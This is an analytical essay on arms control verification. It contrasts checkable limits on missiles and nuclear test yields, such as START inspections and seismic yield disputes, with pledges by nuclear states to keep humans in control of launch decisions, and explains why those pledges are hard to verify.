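# Verifying limits on automation compared with verifying limits on capability

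## What a limit on automation is and what verification must show

Verification, in arms control, means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Most of its methods were developed for objects that outsiders can count or measure. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 700 deployed launchers (missiles and heavy bombers ready for use) and provided for inspections to check the count. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). A promise that a human will authorize every launch is a different kind of commitment. The main nuclear powers have made such promises in varying words, collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

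If a treaty allows 700 deployed launchers, an inspector who counts 701 has found a violation, whatever their owner says. It is harder to verify a rule that missiles can be launched only on an officer's order. Seeing the missiles, consoles and officers at a launch site tells an inspector little about whether a missile could be launched without that order, because the answer depends on software, procedure and what the officers' superiors have told them to do. Governments and researchers now propose similar rules for armed drones and other systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Whether anyone could verify these rules depends on exactly what they limit and how quickly a party could abandon them.

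### Three kinds of limit

A capability limit is a rule on what a party may possess or build, such as a cap on the number of missiles or on explosive yield. A use limit governs when or how a party may use something it may lawfully have. An automation limit is a use limit that reserves a decision to a human.

Some rules are easy to classify. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are capability limits, because states that join them may not produce or stockpile the weapons. A ban on bombing cities is a use limit, because it lets states keep their bombers and restricts only the choice of target. It does not limit automation, since a pilotless bomber could pick out a remote airfield by itself without breaking the rule, and a general who ordered a raid on a city would break it.

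The international ban on blinding lasers is harder to classify. It forbids the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but, as Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, does not limit a laser's power or any other technical characteristic. Whoever applies the ban therefore has to judge the designer's purpose, whereas applying a missile treaty would involve counting missiles.

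A ban on launching without a human order is an automation limit. A state could own a launcher able to fire automatically and still comply, as long as its crews never switched that function on. A ban on owning such a launcher would be a capability limit in form, but the banned capability might be only a few lines of code, which an outsider would find nearly as hard to detect as the function's use. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone while an operator watches, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. A state using the drone this way could comply with a ban on automated attacks while violating a ban on owning drones capable of them.

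### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation limits usually refer to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person selects or approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person plays no part once the system is running.

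The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), has no glossary entry for the loop but makes similar distinctions. Under its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system that gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system should "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the semi-autonomous category to a human in the loop, the supervised one to a human on the loop, and full autonomy to a human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 directive changed the 2012 version's "human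 operator" to "operator", but also that the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

A weapon with a human in the loop can still do a good deal alone. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous system may find and track possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. Just Security's analysis describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, only for the tanks to have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive's wording leaves open whether the original approval still covers each tank. A rule on nuclear launches would also need to define precisely what one approval covers, because a single human order could release one missile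 or several hundred.

Public usage is looser still. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* includes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. Yet the directive covers weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit them. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean a commander's decision to deploy the weapon, without approval of each shot.

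Some critics would drop the image altogether. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that it helped in discussing simple, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes the related point that autonomy now lies partly in the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, well before any drone or missile is involved. A person who approves every strike may therefore be approving a list that a program drew up. These are good reasons to distrust the phrase as a measure of how much a human decides. It does still indicate whether the system waits for a person before it acts, which a verifier of an automation limit would have to establish.

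National definitions also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. States that want to hold one another to a human-authorization rule would therefore have to write their own definition into the agreement.

### The steps of verification

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) starts from the United Nations' definition of verification, which is gathering, combining and analyzing information to judge whether a party is doing what it agreed to do. In practice, verification requires a rule, something observable that corresponds to the rule, a way to collect that information, a judgment about what it means and enough time to respond.

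The rule must be clear enough for both sides to recognize a breach. Before the First World War, states had banned only poison gas delivered in projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, and Lamberth and Scharre observe that the wording technically allowed this.

An observable is a physical sign of compliance or violation that an outsider can detect. Negotiators have sometimes written rules about what they could observe instead of what actually worried them. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles, including some that might have carried conventional warheads, because a rule against only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to check. A promise of human authorization has no similarly obvious observable.

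The Foreign Service Journal (2009) lists the ways of collecting evidence: satellites and other technical sensors, data exchanges, cooperative measures in which the inspected party makes satellite observation easier, and on-site inspections. Inspectors can find what a satellite would miss, but the host state has to consent to every element of the visit, and the findings cover only one place at one time. Treaties refer to a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors as national technical means. Allan Krass's 1985 book *Verification*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that the treaties relying on this phrase never defined it. Each side wanted to keep some of its methods secret.

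Judging evidence is more subjective than gathering it. Krass argues that a satellite photograph can reveal suspicious activity, but officials must then decide whether the activity is a violation, and the political atmosphere inevitably influences their decision. They must also decide whether the violation matters. The large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk plainly broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

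### Detection in time

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator and former Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known standard for how good verification has to be. He said verification is effective if, when the other side exceeds a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", one can detect the violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Under this standard, small or harmless breaches may go undetected. Krass had reached much the same view from almost 40 years of arms control experience, concluding in a study for SIPRI that a verification system can stay workable only if the standard is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response.

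Nitze's standard contains a comparison of times. Start a clock when a party decides to break a limit. It gains the benefit once it has undone the restraint, and the time this takes is the reversal time. The other side needs a detection time to learn what is happening, and after that a response time to do something that cancels the advantage. It can deny the benefit only if

detection time + response time < reversal time.

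Suppose a state decides to build and arm 100 missile silos beyond its limit, which takes 24 months. Satellites detect the digging after three months, and the rival needs another 12 to strengthen its own forces. The rival is therefore ready after 15 months, nine months before the silos are. Now suppose the state has promised to keep a human approval step in its launch software, and a technician can disable that step in ten minutes. The table shows the calculations for both cases, using invented round numbers.

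| Violation and means of detection | Detection time | Response time | Reversal time | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 extra silos, satellites | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | Yes |
| Approval step disabled, monthly inspections | up to 30 days | 1 day | 10 minutes | No |
| Approval step disabled, automatic alarm | 1 minute | 1 day | 10 minutes | No |

Monthly inspections may not find the change within thirty days, or at all, because the technician could restore the setting before each visit. Lamberth and Scharre raise the reverse problem, that a state could pass an inspection and change its software as soon as the inspectors had left, which is far quicker than building another missile.

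The alarm removes nearly all of the detection time, but the condition still fails because the response alone takes longer than the reversal. Better sensors alone cannot fix this, so either the restraint must take longer to undo or the rival must have a response ready in advance. A five-minute response would meet the condition in the last row, since detection and response would take six minutes and the reversal takes ten, but it would leave almost no time to tell a violation from a fault. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a routine software improvement just before a conflict could set off such an alarm and look like cheating. A state that had to respond within five minutes would also have a strong reason to automate its own decisions.

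The condition is easier to meet when a violation brings little advantage. If a state's missile submarines would survive any first strike, a rival may gain nothing worth denying by automating its own launches, so a slow response would meet Nitze's standard. But his standard considers only what the cheater gains. States also want humans to authorize launches because software can fail, and an accidental launch does damage whether or not anyone sought an advantage. A rule requiring human authorization could therefore meet Nitze's standard and still leave the risk of an accidental launch.

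### How much verification is enough

Total certainty is unobtainable, as the foreword to Krass's book puts it, so governments must decide how much verification is enough for each agreement. Their answers have followed their military doctrines. In the 1960s and 1970s American officials spoke of "adequate" verification, and many of them thought that marginal changes between two very large arsenals made no military difference. By the 1980s the official term was "effective" verification, and under the doctrine that accompanied it, even a marginal superiority was valuable. Officials could therefore find the same satellites sufficient in the earlier period but not in the later one. Krass adds that people arguing over verification are very often disagreeing about whether arms control is worth having.

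A verification method that falls short of Nitze's standard can still be useful. Mittelsteadt argues that verification also aims to discourage cheating. A government that cannot be sure of escaping detection may decide not to cheat, even if its rivals could not count on catching it in time. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and a limit on automation might be somewhat verifiable, but not enough for a state that stakes its survival on the limit.

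States have also signed agreements with no verification. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 against gas warfare did not provide for inspections, and neither does the ban on blinding lasers, which Lamberth and Scharre count as a success so far. The mine and cluster munition bans ask their members to be open about destroying stockpiles but do not require formal inspections. Lamberth and Scharre attribute much of the compliance with arms control to reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will answer a violation in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying the Geneva Protocol that it would cease to bind them if another country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always drew violations from the other.

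Reciprocity can replace inspection only where the injured side can recognize the breach. Soldiers know when gas has reached their trench, but the survivors of a missile strike could not tell from the damage whether a person had approved the launch.

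## How limits on missiles and test yields are verified

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades verifying two kinds of capability limit, on long-range missiles and on the explosive yield of nuclear tests. They began with satellites and distant seismometers, and later admitted each other's inspectors to missile bases and test sites. In both cases negotiators limited or measured a substitute for what worried them, and most disputes were about how well the substitute worked.

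### Counting launchers from orbit

The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, relied on national technical means of verification, such as satellites. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which take a long time to dig and cannot move, but not spare missiles inside a warehouse. The agreement on offensive weapons therefore limited launchers but not stored missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to conceal its forces in ways that impeded verification. The agreements did not specify which activities would impede it.

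SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, also restricted changes to the missiles themselves. To check compliance, each side monitored the other's telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The treaty prohibited either side from deliberately denying the other telemetry where this would impede verification. But it did not specify which data verification required, so the country conducting the test decided what it could encrypt. The treaty also included a simple exchange of weapon totals and required visible differences between some types of bomber.

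### Counting warheads

A satellite cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose, so the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) relied on flight tests. A missile with several warheads maneuvers before releasing each one, and the other side could count these maneuvers from the telemetry, even if the missile released nothing. Every missile of a given type was then counted as carrying the largest number of warheads tested on that type.

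Suppose a country tests a missile with ten warheads, then deploys 50 of these missiles with six warheads each. If every missile is counted as carrying the number of warheads its type was tested with, the country has 500 warheads, although only 300 are on the missiles. This rule overstates the force, but a rival needs to know only the type of missile and how many there are. START supported the rule by banning encryption on almost all flight tests and requiring the two sides to exchange tapes of the test data. Each side could also inspect ten missiles a year to confirm that none carried more warheads than the number counted for its type.

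Under New START, which entered into force in 2011, the parties counted the warheads actually on each missile. They declared these numbers in a shared database and updated it every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, and the database listed which identifiers belonged at each base. The parties had to notify each other when a missile moved between facilities, and at least 48 hours before it left the factory.

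Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year to check the declarations. Ten of these were at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors compared the identifiers at the base with the database, then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The host could put a separate cover over each cone, which hid the design but left the number visible. The other eight were at places such as storage sites, repair facilities and test ranges. The Congressional Research Service reports that in the treaty's first 11 months the two countries exchanged over 1,700 notifications, and American teams made 16 inspections and Russian teams 17.

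### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

Inspectors sometimes had to identify a missile without seeing it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and could fly 10,500 kilometers. Both were road-mobile, and the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to house SS-25s. American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20.

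The solution was to measure the fast neutrons coming from the warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team visited one base of each kind in the summer of 1989 and took benchmark readings, which their Soviet escorts confirmed. At later inspections, the team took readings only from outside each canister, while the hosts watched and recorded the same data. The inspectors accepted a missile as permitted if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister.

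The margin could be this wide because the inspectors did not need a precise measurement. Three similar warheads should emit about three times as many neutrons as one, a far larger difference than 50 percent. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the hosts to open, which guarded against a canister that gave the right reading but contained the wrong missile. The inspectors learned which missile was present without examining its warheads. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

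### How much a few inspections can reveal

Ten inspections a year cannot establish how many warheads a country has deployed, but they can make cheating risky. Suppose a force has N missiles, k of which carry too many warheads, and inspectors examine n different missiles at random. They miss the violation only if every missile they choose is one of the N − k that comply. The chance that they find at least one violation is therefore

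P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. For 300 missiles, 30 of them overloaded, the chance that ten inspections all miss is 270/300 × 269/299 × … × 261/291, or about 0.34. The chance of catching the violation in one year is therefore about 66 percent. The table gives the result for violations of different sizes. The three-year column assumes that inspectors draw a fresh sample each year and that the extra warheads stay in place.

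| Overloaded missiles out of 300 | Chance of detection in one year | Chance of detection in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 66% | 96% |
| 60 | 90% | More than 99% |

A single overloaded missile would probably escape notice, but it would make little military difference. A violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide for long, which is roughly what Nitze's standard requires. This works only if inspections come at short notice, because a host with several days' warning could remove the extra warheads first.

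The same formula applies to sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the 18 inspections under New START had to cover 35 Russian sites, while the original START had covered 70 sites across four former Soviet states. If one of the 35 sites held a violation and each inspection went to a different site, the chance of inspecting that site within a year would be 18/35, or 51 percent. The formula does not cover an undeclared missile in a forest, because inspectors choose only from the N missiles or sites that the host has declared.

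### Missiles that move

This gap was the main reason for the disputes over mobile missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 on trucks and the ten-warhead SS-24 on trains. American analysts doubted that satellites could count either reliably. They also feared that the Soviet Union would stockpile hidden missiles and use them to reload its launchers during a war.

START's verification system followed each mobile missile from the factory to its destruction. American inspectors lived beside the assembly plant at Votkinsk and counted the missiles that left. The plant was fenced, with a single gate for any vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, had to announce movements between bases and report when missiles dispersed for an exercise. Inspectors could then check the serial numbers of the missiles that came back. START also allowed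 each side no more than 250 stored missiles of the mobile types, which limited how quickly either side could enlarge its deployed force.

New START dropped the permanent post at Votkinsk, the exercise notices, and the inspections that followed exercises. Critics objected that the United States would no longer have an independent count of new missiles. Russia would supply the serial numbers itself, they said, so it might give two missiles the same number or slip extra missiles into a convoy returning from an exercise. American negotiators answered that they had already counted Russia's missiles for 15 years, and that Russia was adding only six or seven a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. The Union of Concerned Scientists also judged, in *Verification of New START*, that the remaining measures would reveal any militarily significant breach. It was reasonable to accept fewer checks in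 2010 on these grounds, but the case depended partly on Russia continuing to build missiles slowly.

### Estimating a test's yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismometers around the world easily detect an explosion of this size. It is harder to estimate its yield accurately enough to tell whether it exceeded the limit.

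Analysts start with the P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the earth and usually reach a seismometer first. They calculate a magnitude from the size of these waves, average it over many stations, and convert it to a yield with a formula derived from explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this version for large explosions in Nevada:

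log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so an error of only 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about a third.

The rock under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so an explosion there produces a larger signal at distant stations. Evernden and Marsh put the difference at 0.45 units of magnitude, which analysts must subtract before using the Nevada formula. Consider what happens if they do not:

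1. A 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.70, since 1.25 × 5.70 − 4.95 = 2.18, the logarithm of 150.
2. The same explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 5.70 + 0.45 = 6.15.
3. The Nevada formula converts 6.15 to a logarithm of 2.74, which corresponds to about 550 kilotons.

A test exactly at the limit would therefore seem to have more than three times the permitted yield. American officials had reason to expect this error, because in 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

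### The dispute over Soviet tests

When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring center reported several Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific review panel accepted that the formula needed a correction. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the panel chose about half the value the seismic data supported, to avoid underestimating Soviet yields. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2. With this value, the 150-kiloton explosion in the example would still appear to be just over 300 kilotons.

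From 1981 to 1990, the US executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh tested the charge with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the earth's surface and lose little energy to the hot rock that weakens P waves. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as large as those from Rayleigh waves. A correction of about 0.45 would remove this discrepancy.

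Even with the correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the largest Soviet tests since 1978, with individual estimates from 155 to 195. They thought the tests might have slightly exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, the correction might still be too small, or local rock might have affected the readings. Van der Vink and Paine found that all the Soviet results fell within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons. Seismology could rule out the enormous violations that the uncorrected formula suggested, but it was less able to distinguish 150 kilotons from 170.

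Officials also disagreed about what this uncertainty meant. American analysts said their method was accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of their estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations found this accuracy adequate, because repeated tests above the limit would be detected and a single one would bring little advantage. In the 1980s Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a country planning a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of seeing it measured at 150 or below, and an equal chance of seeing it measured above 600.

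Analysts could have narrowed the range by combining several methods. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, the combined uncertainty factor is K^(1/√Z). Two methods accurate to a factor of two give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Calibration would have helped too, because analysts could have derived the right correction directly from Soviet tests of known yield. The treaty's original protocol provided for exchanging such data on ratification, but the United States delayed ratifying, and the two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

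### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted yields measured at the test site. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, presents the argument that distant seismometers were not accurate enough and that a method called CORRTEX could replace them. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the nuclear device. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

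The administration claimed that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The cable had to be placed carefully, because an error of one meter in the measured distance could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismology would do about as well. CORRTEX also could not measure secret tests, because technicians had to install the cable beforehand.

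In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's specialists observe a nuclear test on its territory. CORRTEX measurements at the Nevada test put the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield. The State Department maintained that the test complied with the treaty.

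If the Soviet figure was right, CORRTEX had overestimated the yield by 11 to 16 percent, well within its claimed accuracy. The episode therefore did not discredit the method, but it showed that an honest party could appear to violate the treaty even with instruments beside the explosion. The treaty already allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because designers could not predict yields exactly, but no comparable rule specified how far a measurement had to exceed 150 kilotons to prove a violation.

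The Senate approved the treaty in 1990, after the two governments agreed on new verification procedures. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the long delay came mostly from the Reagan and Bush administrations' opposition to a complete test ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which supported a ban, but a former Pentagon official made a similar point soon after leaving office in 1988. He said some colleagues valued CORRTEX for its limitations, since time spent on it would delay a ban on all testing.

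### Why these limits were checkable

Missiles remain in place long enough for inspectors to find them. Inspectors who miss an overloaded missile in one year's sample may find it in the next, which is why the chances of detection in the table rise over three years. An explosion lasts only an instant, but seismometers in many countries record it, and the country that conducted the test cannot alter those records. Analysts could therefore reanalyze old Soviet tests when they had a better correction.

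There were also few missiles and tests to check. Ten inspections have a useful chance of detecting a violation among several hundred missiles but would reveal little among several million. The Soviet Union conducted about 278 underground explosions in the 14 years before the Senate approved the test treaty, few enough for seismologists to study each large one. Limits on smaller, more easily hidden weapons were harder to verify, and START left nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles to separate declarations without inspections.

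Building more missiles was slow, so the reversal time was long. The physical signs of compliance also changed little between inspections. Inspectors could use the neutron readings of 1989 as a benchmark on later visits because an SS-25 still carried one warhead. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make the related point in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts on each side could independently check such physical measurements against objective standards.

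### Violations and lost access

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those for the INF Treaty, START and New START. Under weaker systems, international inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The record of the stronger systems is encouraging, although it would not include violations that nobody detected.

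Detecting a violation did not always restore compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records the American finding that Russia had developed a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. Russia denied the charge, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

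Inspections under New START ended years before the treaty's limits did. The two governments paused visits in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors. When it suspended the treaty in February 2023, it stopped providing data and notifications but said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. As Fujimoto and Benz note, the treaty expired in February 2026.

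Satellites can still photograph silos, submarines and bomber bases, but they cannot count the warheads on a missile as an inspector can. This matters more under a rule like New START's, which allowed missiles of the same type to carry different numbers of warheads. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2011 that data collected under START would remain useful while the same weapons stayed in service. The data becomes less useful as Russia replaces the missiles that American inspectors examined.

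## Why a promise of human authorization leaves nothing to observe from outside

The limits on missiles and test yields gave outsiders something physical to measure, such as a silo, a neutron count or a seismic wave. Seven nuclear-armed states have issued statements supporting human control over nuclear weapons, but a state could break most of these promises without changing anything a satellite could photograph or an inspector would notice.

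### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy and did not mention AI. That October, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* made a similar commitment to keep a human "in the loop", which also covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

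In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American official Chris McGuire recalls that when he proposed such a pledge at the White House in mid-2021, Defense Department staff were puzzled that anyone would want one. He thinks the sentence got into the review largely because those staff had more pressing concerns.

American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that in November 2024 the two presidents affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), the national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement was only a shared sentence in the two governments'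 summaries of the meeting, and Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement.

The table compares these statements with later ones collected by the Arms Control Association. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover "informing" that decision, which seems to include the warnings and advice that reach a leader.

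| Statement | Key words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, July 2022 | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Informing the decision, making it and carrying it out |
| US posture review, October 2022 | "informing and executing decisions by the President" | The same, including decisions to stop |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
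| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general, with no stage specified |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions only |
| Russia, national report, 2026 | human judgment plays "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Nuclear weapons, with no stage specified |
| US, national report, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | The same as in October 2022, without the words "all actions critical to" |

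The Arms Control Association notes that these states have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that none of them has fully explained which actions must be left to humans. Russia has opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The commander of its missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", a judgment about present technology that does not rule out doing so later.

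The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, shows how little the existing wording might require. He imagines a fully automated chain that processes satellite and radar data and gives a confident recommendation to launch to a national leader who has no other information. He argues that this would technically keep a human in the loop. The word "informing" in the American pledge could be read as forbidding such a chain, but Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warnings.

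Attempts to spread the pledge have had mixed results. An American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 originally included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, the sentence was removed after officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned it, partly because they feared it would make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reported that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus.

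A new administration can also replace the policy documents that contain these pledges. In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official told the Senate that the department planned no new posture review and considered the 2018 review sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The United States repeated the human-control pledge two months later. By August, the Arms Control Association (2026) was reporting that a separate Nuclear Strategy Review would change the guidance for using nuclear weapons.

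### From sensor to launch

A leader's decision is one link in a long chain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general John Shanahan (2025) writes that the American chain consists of facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for it. Human control could depend on any of these, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

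Missile warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. Software turns their signals into a warning, so any requirement for a person to review the signals first would be in code or a written procedure. Other countries can photograph the radars and follow the satellites, but they cannot see the code.

Officers then assess whether the warning is real, relying mainly on procedure and training. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI system using only sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape supplies all the data a real attack would. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A foreign observer might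 learn that officers work in a warning center, but not whether they question the computer or pass on what it reports.

Next, advisers recommend a response. Much of this work happens in peacetime, when US Strategic Command selects targets and the defense secretary approves the plans. Written procedures set out the human steps, but software may increasingly help to prepare the options. Outsiders can read the published outline of the process but cannot see whether a person or software wrote a particular recommendation. Shanahan warns that leaders themselves may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. A foreign inspector would be even less likely to find out.

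Law and doctrine state that only the leader can order nuclear use. India's published rule is that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorize it. Lin notes that in every known system the leader's order passes down a human chain of command rather than launching the missiles directly. But one order can cover a great deal. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region attack their targets without further approval. He stresses that the United States has no such nuclear systems now. An outsider could not tell from the weapons how much a single approval covered.

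The people who receive the order must authenticate it, usually by checking codes. Some weapons also have permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching them without the right code. This control is in hardware and software, and states usually keep the details secret. It also tests only whether the order carries the correct code, so a computer that held the codes could pass the same test as a president.

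At the final link, two American missile officers must act together to launch. The human step is built into the hardware as well as the training, and a visitor to the launch center could see the two seats and the switches. But the United States can also launch these missiles by radio from an aircraft, so watching the officers operate their switches would not reveal every route to a launch. To verify that a human was always necessary, an inspector would have to show that no other route existed, including one hidden in software.

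### The argument from software

The case against verifying a human-authorization rule has four premises:

1. A launch computer that waits for human approval and one that does not can be the same machine, connected to the same missiles.
2. The difference between them can be a single setting.
3. An inspector can check the setting only by examining the code that is actually running, which would expose some of the owner's most sensitive secrets.
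4. The owner can change the code after the inspector leaves.

If all four are true, an outsider cannot know whether the rule is in force at any given moment. The setting can be written as one line of logic:

launch = attack reported AND (human approves OR approval not required).

The table shows what the computer does with approval required and not required.

| Computer reports an attack | Human approves | Launch if approval is required | Launch if approval is not required |
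|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |

When no attack is reported, a launch system that requires human approval and one that doesn't both do nothing. If the computer reports an attack and the human approves, both launch. They behave differently only when the computer reports an attack and the human refuses. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 were roughly of this kind, since computers reported attacks, people disbelieved them and no missiles were launched. This was good evidence that humans stood between warning and launch on those occasions. It is not evidence about the software in use today, and no government would arrange another such alarm to reassure a rival.

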